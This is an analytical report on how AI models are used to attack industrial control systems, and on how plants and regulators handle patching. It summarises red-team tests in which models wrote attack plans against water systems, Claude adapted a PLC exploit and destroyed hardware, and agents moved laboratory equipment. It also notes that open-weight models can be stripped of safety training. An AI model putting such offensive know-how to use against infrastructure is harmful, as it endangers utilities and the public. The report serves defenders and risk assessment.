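The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh wrote that continuing progress in the models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". It told organisations to reassess their risk, reduce what they expose to the internet and install patches within hours.

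The advice on exposure applies to plants as much as to offices, as the July attacks on American water utilities showed. Patching within hours is practical for office computers, but a plant that plans its outages weeks ahead can rarely do it.

In November, before these results, the agency's chief predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Zero Energy supports only part of this forecast. It makes AI-driven intrusions into infrastructure operators' IT systems look likely, and some have already happened in Switzerland, but it is weaker evidence for attacks on their pumps and breakers.

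### Plans for attacks on industrial systems

The company Frenos tested AI models on industrial targets without letting them attack anything. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models. In 2,520 of these tests, the model had to write a complete attack plan, for example against the software that monitors water treatment. If Frenos divided the planning tests evenly, each model had about 250 of them, enough that the large differences between models are not just chance.

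Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest foreign one succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the strongest American one in 5.2 per cent.

Oddly, a freely available model beat three frontier models. Those three may have reasoned less well, or they may have refused some of the requests, in which case their scores reflect their safeguards more than their ability. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or tell which explanation is right or whether the three best models are on general sale.

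Frenos gave the models information about the targets and asked them to put together the steps towards a set objective, so the 90 per cent figure measures success at planning, not the chance of a successful attack. In a real operation, gathering that information is a large part of the work. The intruders in Ukraine needed months inside three companies' networks to collect it, and the makers of ZionSiphon seem never to have had it. A plan also assumes that the equipment behaves as described, and the Triton attackers discovered that a live controller may not.

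Alarming results help Frenos's business, but its method may have understated what the models can do. Harry Thomas, its chief technology officer, said the researchers used a fairly simple set-up and that a more capable one could have helped the models. He also thought AI could map a plant's network slowly and quietly after a break-in, because a slow pace is no problem for it.

Sabin points out that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even an unsuccessful attack may disrupt the process. Tests that count such an attack only as a failure don't measure this risk. A clumsy attempt that scores zero in a test range might stop the pump if it were made on the equipment in the water tank's cabinet.

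### Claude and a real controller

*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026), published on 1 September 2026, describes tests in which Vedere Labs, the research team at the network security company Forescout, used Claude against its own programmable logic controllers (PLCs), of a kind that water utilities and other industries use. The team already had an attack that let an intruder run their own software over a network on one model of controller from the German maker WAGO. The researchers wanted to know whether Claude could adapt the attack to a different WAGO model.

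With researchers' help, Claude adapted an existing attack to work on a programmable logic controller (PLC). The work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and used $535.74 worth of tokens, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. Once the adapted attack worked, Claude wrote several more working programs for the controller. The researchers supplied the original attack and the controllers to practise on, and needed considerable expertise to get Claude past dead ends and false leads.

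The tests also accidentally destroyed some of the hardware. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public register of AI incidents, focuses on this damage. Destroying a controller is a failure for a researcher or an attacker who wants lasting control, but it is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a pump. Replacing the device may also take a small utility much longer than restoring its program.

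Security Affairs' *$536 and 8 Hours* argues that the fragility of the process is a more important finding than its success. That seems right as of September 2026. The test belongs at the third degree on the scale of AI involvement, because experts decided what to do when something went wrong. A newcomer with the same model and budget would probably have stopped at one of the dead ends, possibly with a broken controller.

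The test is still relevant to the skills attackers need. Groups with little knowledge have so far concentrated on equipment they can break into without exploiting a software flaw, and Forescout cites the American water utilities as an example. If owners disconnect those controllers and set proper passwords, attackers will need to exploit flaws, and an attack on one model of PLC often fails on another. Adapting an attack used to require a specialist with plenty of time. In the test it took only eight and a half hours, but it still involved a specialist.

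### How far behind the freely available models are

OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable models on computers they control, so they can block requests, watch for misuse and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and gives up those controls. Anyone can then run the model privately, remove much of its safety training and pass on copies. Attackers who want the skills measured in these tests without the developer's safeguards would therefore look to open-weight models. How soon they get those skills depends on how far open-weight models trail the most capable ones.

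In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on short exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a long attack on a network, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI trusts its ranges less for this comparison because it has few of them, but a long network attack is closer than a short exercise to what a plant would face.

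The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude. Its occasional refusals hardly slowed AISI's tests.

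If the gap holds, by about the end of 2026 an open-weight model could match the version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower. Between March and June 2027, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November. These dates are extrapolations, and AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

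*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says these attacks have become cheaper, largely because attackers can combine packaged attack agents with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, so they have not yet needed the abilities that the Astra models showed on Zero Energy.

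## From access to physical damage: which skills still matter

The "skill barrier" that AI is said to lower consists of several skills. To damage a plant, an attacker usually has to write software, recognise industrial equipment on a network, understand the process at that plant, and get past its safety systems and operators. AI models can now do much of the software writing and a good part of the equipment recognition. The evidence on whether they can supply process knowledge is mixed, and there is hardly any evidence on whether they can help defeat safety systems.

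### Writing software

The evidence that AI helps attackers is strongest for writing code. Claude wrote the Monterrey intruder's main program, and the American agencies' August warning describes AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers.

Jimmy Wylie, the Dragos analyst who examined ZionSiphon, tried to recreate FrostyGoop, the program that Dragos linked to the Lviv heating outage, using Claude and other coding assistants. He presented the results early in 2026 at S4x26, a control-system security conference in Miami. The trade site IIoT World reports that the assistants sped up the work but struggled with the finer points of DNP3. A working attack program still required someone who could build a test setup and fit the program to a particular plant. IIoT World prepared its summary partly with AI tools and wrongly calls DNP3 proprietary, so its details may be unreliable. The assistants Wylie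 used are also old by now. If the trend that the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured in February has held, the length of the tasks models can complete has roughly quadrupled since the talk.

Cheap attack code may also change which targets are worth attacking. Some industrial systems exist in only a dozen copies, so attack code written for one of them had no other use. Victor Wieczorek, who heads offensive security at the consultancy GuidePoint, says this no longer matters when the effort comes to "$3 and three minutes with an LLM" (Alspach, 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*).

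The best-documented cost is much higher, at about $500, which Forescout spent adapting an attack to one WAGO controller. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* quotes its researchers' conclusion that "it can be done, but it's not as easy as it sounds". They expect most attackers to prefer easier targets for now. But $500 is very little compared with a specialist's wages, and negligible for a government that wanted to attack a particular plant. The test still required specialists and hardware to practise on.

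### Recognising industrial equipment

In Monterrey, Claude identified the industrial gateway for an intruder who had shown no knowledge of control systems. AI agents have since gone further in tests by Booz Allen, a large American consulting firm that sells security services, on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the firm's agents met every objective in eight scenarios. They navigated unfamiliar systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one run, an agent went from a compromised device at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

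This is the clearest public evidence that agents can recognise industrial controllers and perform basic operations on them without an industrial specialist operating the agents. The Monterrey intruder's model had stopped at a login page. But a laboratory differs from a plant that has been extended over thirty years, where controllers may be mislabelled or unlabelled. Recognising a controller's make also does not reveal what it is wired to.

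Finding equipment was never the scarcest skill. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Cato Networks, a network security company, counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from Modbus devices between September and November 2025, aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to change values came from a single machine. Automated tools had made it easy to look for equipment before agents arrived, and very few of the people looking tried to change anything. Some of them were probably researchers, and others may not have known what to change.

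AI therefore helps attackers more inside a network than on the open internet, where ready-made scanners already find exposed controllers. In *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026), Paul Shaver, head of operational technology at the security firm Armadin, says that agents can already survey a network without necessarily setting off alerts.

### Understanding one plant's process

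In the second quarter of 2026, an intruder changed valve settings on the refrigeration system of an Israeli food producer. Liquid carbon dioxide got into the compressors and destroyed them. The replacements did not match the originals, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, blames Cyber Isnaad Front, a hacker persona it believes the Iranian state directs.

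Help Net Security contrasts this case with ZionSiphon, whose makers never wrote the code that would have opened a valve, and argues that the difference is entirely due to knowledge of the machinery. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing that liquid will destroy a compressor requires refrigeration engineering. Kaspersky, the Russian security company, reached a similar view after reviewing about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the same quarter. Its researchers wrote that many attempts to interfere with industrial equipment look "either timid, lazy, or clumsy".

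Damage is weaker evidence of process knowledge than it seems, though. The intruder at the Risevatnet dam also opened a valve fully, apparently without knowing how much water the river could take. Someone who changed settings at the food plant without understanding them might have wrecked the same compressors by luck. Help Net Security reports no use of AI in the food plant attack, so the incident shows that process knowledge helps attackers, but not where they will get it.

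Attackers can get some of the process knowledge they need from other attackers. In its annual review of 2025, summarised by Sivesind (2026) in *OT/ICS Report*, Dragos describes one group that breaks in through devices at the network's edge and hands the access to a second group with control-system expertise, which cuts the time from break-in to effect from weeks to days. Other groups have been copying configuration files and alarm data, and studying how commands travel from operator screens through drives and meters to the machinery. Dragos calls this "the removal of the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences, in a passage quoted by TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. That barrier is process knowledge, which the groups were acquiring by patiently stealing data, and these accounts do not mention AI.

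A model could make the same theft useful to people with less training. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that anyone determined enough can now feed public drawings and process manuals to a model and learn how a control loop works. That is right for a standard product with a published manual, but less convincing for a particular plant, whose drawings are usually private and often out of date. A model would be more useful to an intruder who has already stolen the plant's own files, which it could certainly explain. The attackers in the spring campaign against American controllers copied such files, but investigators have not reported any use of a model to interpret them.

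In the tests so far, this knowledge came from outside the models. Frenos gave its models information about the targets. Anthropic provided the model for its work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory that had the expertise and physical equipment for realistic testing.

For some targets, attackers need neither an engineer nor an AI model to predict the damage, because everyone knows that frozen food spoils in a warm freezer. In October 2026, hackers got into internet-exposed refrigeration controllers at French supermarkets, and the Paris prosecutor's office counted about 700 victims. Three weeks later, early on 2 November, a similar attack hit more than 50 shops in Belgium, over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and a "limited number" in Sweden. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*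 (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers changed temperature settings and the stock spoiled.

France's cybersecurity agency said the October attackers had reached refrigeration controllers of several brands. If AI is shortening the time attackers need to study equipment, one sign would be attackers who can handle many brands. This case is weak evidence of that, because refrigeration controllers all do much the same thing and nobody has identified the attackers or their tools. The Belgian authorities doubt that anyone ever will.

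### Getting past safety systems and operators

There is no public record of an AI model defeating the safety system of a working plant. Human attackers have a poor record too. The Triton team had years of access and still tripped the shutdown it was trying to subvert. In the spring campaign, human attackers disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns through the ordinary control programs of the PLCs they had reached. A separate safety controller would have been a second target with its own software.

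Operators are also an obstacle to an attacker, but the tests provide little evidence about whether AI agents could get past them. AISI's ranges had no staff watching, and Irregular found that newer models were no better than older ones at avoiding detection. However, Dragos estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of OT networks have any network monitoring, according to Sivesind. In 30 per cent of the incidents Dragos responded to in 2025, the investigation began because someone suspected that something was wrong, and in most of those cases nobody had recorded the data that could have confirmed an attack. An intruder may not need much skill to stay hidden in an unmonitored network.

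### What limits harm after access

Some limits on the damage are purely mechanical. A relief valve opens under pressure, and no message can keep it shut. A dosing pump can deliver only as much chemical as its size allows, whatever the set point. Stored water also limits the harm, as in Braham, where people drew on the town's tower while the crew reloaded the controller. A hilltop tank has an overflow pipe that spills excess water onto the hillside instead of flooding the pump house.

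*2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) points owners to a public database of such protections from Cyber-Informed Engineering, an American programme that designs them into plants. The report calls many of the entries "unhackable". Ginter's employer, Waterfall Security Solutions, sells hardware that controls what can pass into an OT network, so it has a commercial interest here. The claim still holds for mechanical devices, because a device that takes no messages cannot receive a false one, but the device may be too small, badly maintained or missing.

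An attacker who has rewritten the pump's program must then start again on the independent safety system, which runs on a different controller, often with its own protocol. The two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh ended in lost production, which would have been enough for an attacker who wanted only that.

The last limit is staff who can run the plant by hand. Manual operation has ended more of the incidents in this history than anything else, from the Ukrainian substations to the Minnesota wells. Without it, a plant can stop even when no controller has failed. In 2025 attackers twice disabled the Russian government systems that track animal products, and meat plants could not accept deliveries without a certificate from those systems. According to Ginter and colleagues, some plants switched to printed certificates and carried on. Others had automated so thoroughly that they had no manual method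 to return to, and they stopped for several days.

### Where the limits are thin

Small sites have the fewest of these protections. A rural pumping station may have one pump, an overflow pipe and no safety system, with its only operator an hour's drive away. Supermarkets have staff, but the November attack came at night, and the asset at risk was the stock, which can spoil without any mechanical failure.

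Manual operation also requires enough staff. A crew that can open valves by hand at one site for a day cannot do so at forty sites for a month, so an attack that reaches all of a utility's controllers at once is harder to withstand than its effect on any single one would suggest. Each step of automation that saves staff leaves slightly fewer people to do this work.

Spare parts are a less obvious weakness. Many plants use controllers that the manufacturer no longer sells, and keep a few replacements for ordinary breakdowns. If an attack ruins most of the controllers of one kind, the spares will run out, and engineers will have to choose, program, test and install a modern substitute, which Ginter and colleagues expect to take weeks or months. The attack on Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 ruined control devices in this way, though the farms kept generating. An attacker who does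 not understand the process could do lasting harm this way, because destroying a controller's software requires knowledge of the controller but not of the plant, and Forescout's researchers have done it by accident.

### Has expertise stopped being the barrier?

Brian Proctor of Frenos told Greig in August that time had replaced expertise as the barrier. Samuel Linares, who leads industrial security at the consultancy Accenture, went almost as far, telling Alspach that models can guide someone who "doesn't know anything about OT" into doing very dangerous things there. The Booz Allen result supports their view and is newer than most of the evidence against it.

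However, the successful cases still involved experts. Specialists steered Forescout's test, and where nobody with the relevant knowledge checked the model's work, as with ZionSiphon, the result was useless. A model can shorten the study of a product, but an attacker still has to learn about a particular plant from the plant itself. If Proctor is right that time is the only remaining obstacle, monitoring is the most valuable defence because it can catch intruders while they work, but fewer than one network in ten has it.

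Dragos holds that AI speeds up familiar methods and adds nothing specific to control systems. The Monterrey case and Wylie's experiment both fit that description. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, a former branch chief at CISA, likewise told Alspach that AI lets attackers "scale up" ordinary attacks, since little of what he has seen against OT required anything new. But if familiar methods are enough to lock up a town's water controls, speeding them up will put more towns within reach. Dragos also formed its view in the spring, and agents that operate unfamiliar industrial equipment in a laboratory are at least close to a capability specific to control systems, even if each command they send is in the manual.

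History favors the view that process knowledge remains the hard part. Stuxnet's developers probably had a test plant, and for twenty years attackers have achieved less than they intended. But an attacker can do harm without understanding the process. A clumsy attempt can stop fragile equipment that a skilled one would have left running, and the Minnesota attackers locked controllers without knowing what those controllers did. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* reports that many of the worst disruptions of 2025 never involved a controller. Attackers hit the servers and login systems that operators rely on, and staff lost sight of the process or control over it.

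These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different harms. An attacker who only wants things to stop working needs almost no process knowledge, and for that purpose Proctor is nearly right already. An attacker who wants to rupture a particular vessel needs a great deal of process knowledge and a way past the safety system, and there is no public evidence yet that a model can provide both. The main question is whether agents inside a plant's systems can learn how it works, by reading its files and watching its values, before staff notice them. Booz Allen's test suggests they can learn enough to move equipment, but deliberately damaging a protected process is much harder.

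### A worked example with invented figures

The risk of physical damage depends heavily on which skill AI supplies. In an example with invented figures, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a group of plants. One attempt in ten reaches a controller, one in five of those sends a valid command, and one valid command in a hundred causes harm. That gives 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2 harmful events a year, or one every five years.

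| Change | Attempts | Reach a controller | Send a valid command | Cause harm | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| AI helps with commands | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Attempts also double | 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| Exposure then falls tenfold | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

AI help and extra attempts together multiply the harm by eight. If events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year rises from 18 per cent to 80 per cent. Cutting exposure tenfold then brings that chance slightly below 18 per cent, even though there are as many attackers as before the cut and they are just as capable.

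The table also shows that process knowledge is the skill with the most room for improvement. Once 80 per cent of attackers who reach a controller can send a valid command, better software can increase the number who do so by at most a quarter. The chance that a command causes harm starts at one in a hundred, so a model that supplied real process knowledge could raise it many times over. Raising that chance from 0.01 to 0.05 would increase the 1.6 events in the third row to 8.

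This calculation treats all harm alike, though an event might be a boil-water notice or an explosion. It assumes that the probabilities don't affect each other, but attackers who find fewer exposed controllers may turn to the office network, where agents are improving fastest. It also treats events as independent, but one contractor's habits can expose dozens of utilities to the same attack on the same night, which makes quiet years more common and bad years worse. Finally, it ignores motive. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that criminal groups avoid hurting people because it is bad for business, and that governments fear retaliation. A war can change the number of attempts far more than a new AI model does.

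The calculation also omits clumsy attempts, which can change the conclusion. If each attempt that reaches a controller but fails to send a valid command still has a 1 in 200 chance of upsetting the equipment, the 80 such attempts without AI help add 0.4 expected events, bringing the total to 0.6. With AI help, only 20 attempts fail this way, and the total is 0.9. AI therefore raises the expected harm by half, rather than quadrupling it as in the first calculation. As equipment becomes more fragile, the attacker's skill matters less and access to the equipment matters more.

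### Yearly counts of attacks with physical consequences

Ginter and colleagues counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ginter's *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025* reports that this was the first fall in six years. The count includes only deliberate, publicly reported attacks that they accept with high confidence, so the true total is certainly higher. They publish the whole list so others can check it.

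Most of these cases have little to do with the skills discussed above. Peterson (2026), in *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, finds that 23 of the 57 were ransomware, down from 45 the year before, which accounts for most of the fall in the total. Ransomware often encrypts only office computers, and production stops because it depends on them or because managers shut it down as a precaution. In earlier years, about 30 per cent of cases involved a direct compromise of OT. That share would give about 17 of the 57, but this is a rough guess because 65 per cent of the 2025 reports were too vague to show how the attack had affected operations.

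Waterfall highlights a doubling of attacks by governments and politically motivated hackers, from 7 to 14. Peterson, who runs the S4 conference, points out that attacks by governments fell from 6 to 3 while those by hacktivists rose from 1 to 11, and he thinks percentages are useless at this scale. The rise in hacktivist attacks is still worth watching because hacktivists want to cause disruption and usually have modest skills. Ginter and colleagues add that governments use the cheapest method that will do the job, so past attacks probably understate what governments could do.

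The count also depends on what qualifies. It includes the Norwegian dam and a short outage at a small Polish hydroelectric plant, but excludes the attack on the Polish wind and solar farms as a near miss because power kept flowing. It counts incidents rather than sites, although three incidents in 2024 hit 600, 200 and 156 sites.

No full count for 2026 exists yet, and the partial figures measure other things. Kaspersky's 40 or so incidents from the second quarter are mostly phishing, backdoors and ransomware, and only a handful reached machinery. Attackers targeted dozens of American water utilities in July and hundreds of European shops in the autumn. Waterfall published its latest total in March and expects the number to rise again in 2026 or 2027. It excludes retail chains because, it says, industrial companies do not see them as similar targets, so the attack on some 700 French victims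 may add one case or none to its 2026 total.

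## How fast control systems can be patched

In the worked example with 1,000 attempts a year, a tenfold cut in exposure offset the attackers' entire gain from AI. Patching is one way to make such a cut, because it closes software flaws in the gateways and workstations that an intruder has to get through. However, no patch adds the sender check that old protocols lack.

Patching a control system can be slow. Operators may have to wait until a power station's next shutdown to patch the controller that runs its cooling pumps, and that shutdown can be most of a year away.

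### One patch, from notice to restart

Suppose a gas-fired power station shuts down for two weeks every May, and the maker of its cooling-pump PLC announces a flaw in that model.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before the manufacturer publishes the notice that should prompt owners to patch it. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) describes cases in which the company told manufacturers about flaws already under attack, then waited more than 90 days for a public warning while attacks continued elsewhere. By Dragos' count, a quarter of the 2025 advisories offered neither a patch nor any other protection. Many owners use severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first, but Dragos' *OT Vulnerability Management* finds 15 per cent of the scores wrong, and the company's press release for the same annual review gives the figure as 25 per cent. CISA published 508 industrial advisories in 2025, a fifth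 more than the year before, according to EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026).

Next, somebody at the station has to find out whether it owns the affected model and which software version each unit runs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre treats an inventory as the foundation of OT security, because owners without one don't know what they have to protect. The search might take an hour with a good inventory, but otherwise a technician has to go from cabinet to cabinet. Labels don't always show whether a unit is affected, since the flaw may be in a component that many manufacturers build into their products.

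Large organisations struggle with this step too. The US General Services Administration, the federal government's landlord, owns or leases 8,000 properties, many of them with control equipment for power or heating. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that a coalition of security firms and infrastructure operators believes CISA has no full view of what federal agencies own. The coalition blames a gap in responsibility between chief information officers and the people who manage the buildings.

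The station should then try the patch on a spare PLC of the same model, loaded with the same program. A delay of a few milliseconds that no one would notice on an office computer could upset a fast control loop. The station may have no spare, or only one that it keeps for breakdowns. It may also have to wait for the manufacturer to clear the patch. Claroty, which sells security for industrial and medical devices, says many manufacturers require control systems to run at particular patch levels.

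Waiting for a shutdown is usually the longest part of patching a control system. Claroty says OT seldom has routine maintenance windows for security updates, and Power Magazine lists planned outages, coordination with vendors and regulatory approval among the causes of patching delays in substations and power stations. The length of the wait depends on the process. A small water utility may need only one quiet night, while a power station might have to wait for a planned outage in May.

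Installing a patch on one PLC is usually quick, but a two-week shutdown is already full of mechanical work, and the engineers who know the controllers are busy with it. For a utility with forty pumping stations, travel is the main limit. A technician who can visit two sites a day needs four working weeks to reach them all.

After installing a patch, engineers have to check the process as well as the software. They confirm that the PLC still has its program, the readings are right, the pumps start and stop at the set points, the alarms sound, and the safety system still trips. Some of these checks are possible only once the station is running again, when a mistake does the most harm.

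Operators also need a way to undo a bad patch, which requires a saved copy of the program, the old software and ideally a spare controller ready to swap in. Braham's crew used a saved copy to recover from an attack in July, and the same copy would have worked after a bad patch. However, going back to the old software reopens the flaw, and some updates cannot be reversed.

Few owners publish how long each of these steps takes them. The best-known measurement covers organisations in general, most of whose machines are ordinary computers. It comes from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, quoted in Heaton (2026), *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*. The median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days, and organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers. Tenable (2026), a security company that supplied data for the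 report, says that organisations faced far more of these flaws than the year before. Plants are unlikely to patch faster than organisations in general, given the extra steps.

### How fast attackers use a flaw

Published estimates of how quickly attackers act range from under two days to 80 days, mostly because they measure different things. Heaton cites the security company Checkmarx for a median of under two days between disclosure and attack, down from 840 days in 2018. AssurX (2026), which sells compliance software, repeats an average of under five days that a workshop for utilities attributed to CISA analysts. Sivesind gives a median of 24 days for 2025, but that measures the time until somebody publishes a working exploit, which an attacker may use later or never.

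The highest of the four figures comes from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack, down from 120 days in 2025. This figure is also the easiest to interpret, because VulnCheck published how the times were spread. The sample is the 495 flaws that first showed evidence of attacks between January and June 2026. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attacks began on or before the day of publication for 23 per cent of them, within a month for another 15 per cent, and within a year for a further 32 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent had been public for more than a year, and these older flaws raise the median.

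For a plant, the spread in how soon vulnerabilities are exploited matters more than the median. No patching schedule is fast enough for the first 23 per cent, but even a yearly one would have been in time for the last 30 per cent.

Most flaws never reach VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added about 1.4 flaws to the list for every 100 new to the public catalogue, down from 2.7 in late 2023.

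Industrial products show similar rates of exploitation. EmberOT, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, found confirmed attacks on 29 of the 2,203 industrial flaws that scored high or critical in 2024 and 2025, or 1.32 per cent. Dragos puts the share at 4 per cent for 2025, perhaps partly because it includes the gateways and login systems at the edge of the plant, which attackers favour. Both figures are probably too low, since few OT networks have the monitoring that would reveal an attack.

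So far, AI has increased the number of known flaws more than the number that attackers use. The number of published flaws rose 45 per cent from one half-year to the next, while the number under attack rose 10 per cent. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity also checked 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help, and attackers had used 14 of them (1.3 per cent). He concludes that the warnings have been overhyped relative to the evidence. His conclusion is fair for the period he covers, but that period ended in June, before packaged attack agents came into wide use. The fall in the median from 120 to 80 days is also evidence against it.

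The more immediate effect for plant owners is extra work, because someone has to check whether each notice applies. Many more notices may follow. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from its flaw-hunting project, and only 126 had been published as flaws when Garrity wrote.

### Now, next, never

Attackers use few of the published flaws, so an owner who patches in order of publication, or even of severity score, will spend most of the effort on flaws that nobody uses. Dragos instead sorts flaws into three groups. For 2025 it put 3 per cent under "now", which means immediate action, 71 per cent under "next", which means a compensating control or a patch at the next maintenance, and 27 per cent under "never", because fixing them would hardly reduce the risk. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding, and the press release gives 2 per cent for "now".) At 3 per cent, a plant with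 200 applicable flaws in a year would have about six that need immediate action.

Dragos prioritizes flaws by whether attackers are already using them, whether attackers can reach the affected device, and what they could do from there. The last criterion raises the priority of some unremarkable machines, such as the server that hosts the operator screens. A flaw there may give an intruder a view of the whole plant and some control over it, while a flaw in a single flow meter gives access only to that meter. Whether attackers can reach the device matters just as much. Dragos finds that 73 per cent of advisories concern equipment deep inside the plant and 22 per cent concern the boundary with the office network, where intrusions usually begin.

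The "never" group has a sound basis, because patching some flaws would take away nothing that an attacker needs. For example, a flaw might let anybody on the control network stop a PLC when the PLC's protocol already lets them do that with an ordinary command.

The method's first question is a weak point because owners learn that attackers are using a flaw only after someone notices and reports it. Dragos has seen manufacturers withhold such news for three months. A flaw can move from "next" to "now" overnight, so the list needs regular revision. Owners also depend on a company like Dragos, which sells this kind of analysis, to tell them where each flaw belongs.

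### The deadlines in force

Owners of the larger North American power stations, substations and control centres have legal deadlines for dealing with security patches under CIP-007-6, a standard from NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the grid. According to Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026), they must check at least once every 35 calendar days whether newly released patches apply to their equipment. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) explains that they then have another 35 days to install an applicable patch, write a plan for reducing the risk in some other way, or revise an existing plan. A patch released just after a check can therefore wait 70 days before the owner must take one of these steps.

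After that, the patch can wait much longer, because the plan sets its own date. Rosemond notes in *Security Patch Management* that a senior manager at the company, or a delegate, can approve an extension. The power station could comply with a plan that blocks access at the firewall now and schedules the patch for May. This is a reasonable concession to how such plants work, but it means the standard never strictly requires anyone to install a patch.

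A common complaint, repeated on Energy Central, a discussion site for the power industry, is that the rule treats every patch alike, whether it fixes a dangerous flaw or a trivial one. AssurX describes patching as a lasting compliance problem for utilities. The industry receives so many notices that it would do better with a rule that let it ignore most of them and act quickly on the rest.

NERC's *CIP-007-6* exempts owners whose systems all rank as low-impact, as well as nuclear equipment that falls under the nuclear regulator's own security rules. NERC has no authority over water utilities, so none of the Minnesota towns had a patch deadline under the standard.

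In March 2026 the US energy regulator FERC approved a successor, CIP-007-7.1, as one of eleven revised standards. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the date they become mandatory, though owners may adopt them from late November 2026. The revisions are mainly meant to accommodate virtual machines, which are software copies of computers, but FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) also covers devices that cannot meet a requirement. Since 2008 owners of old equipment have been able to apply for an exception instead of scrapping working machinery. The new wording lets owners decide for themselves that a device isn't capable of meeting a requirement and choose an equally effective protection. FERC was concerned that no one would oversee these decisions, so it ordered NERC to write criteria,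 collect reports and send FERC yearly totals.

The strictest deadlines come from CISA and bind only federal civilian agencies. Its directive BOD 26-04, which CISA (2026) announced on 10 June, replaced two older ones and cites AI as a reason to patch quickly. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions that decide the deadline: whether the device is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of flaws that attackers use, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether success would give total or partial control. The deadline is 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade. CyberScoop reports that if all four answers indicate higher risk, the agency has three days and must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

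CISA used the short deadline in late October, when it gave federal agencies until that Thursday to deal with flaws that attackers were already exploiting in PHP, a programming language behind many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

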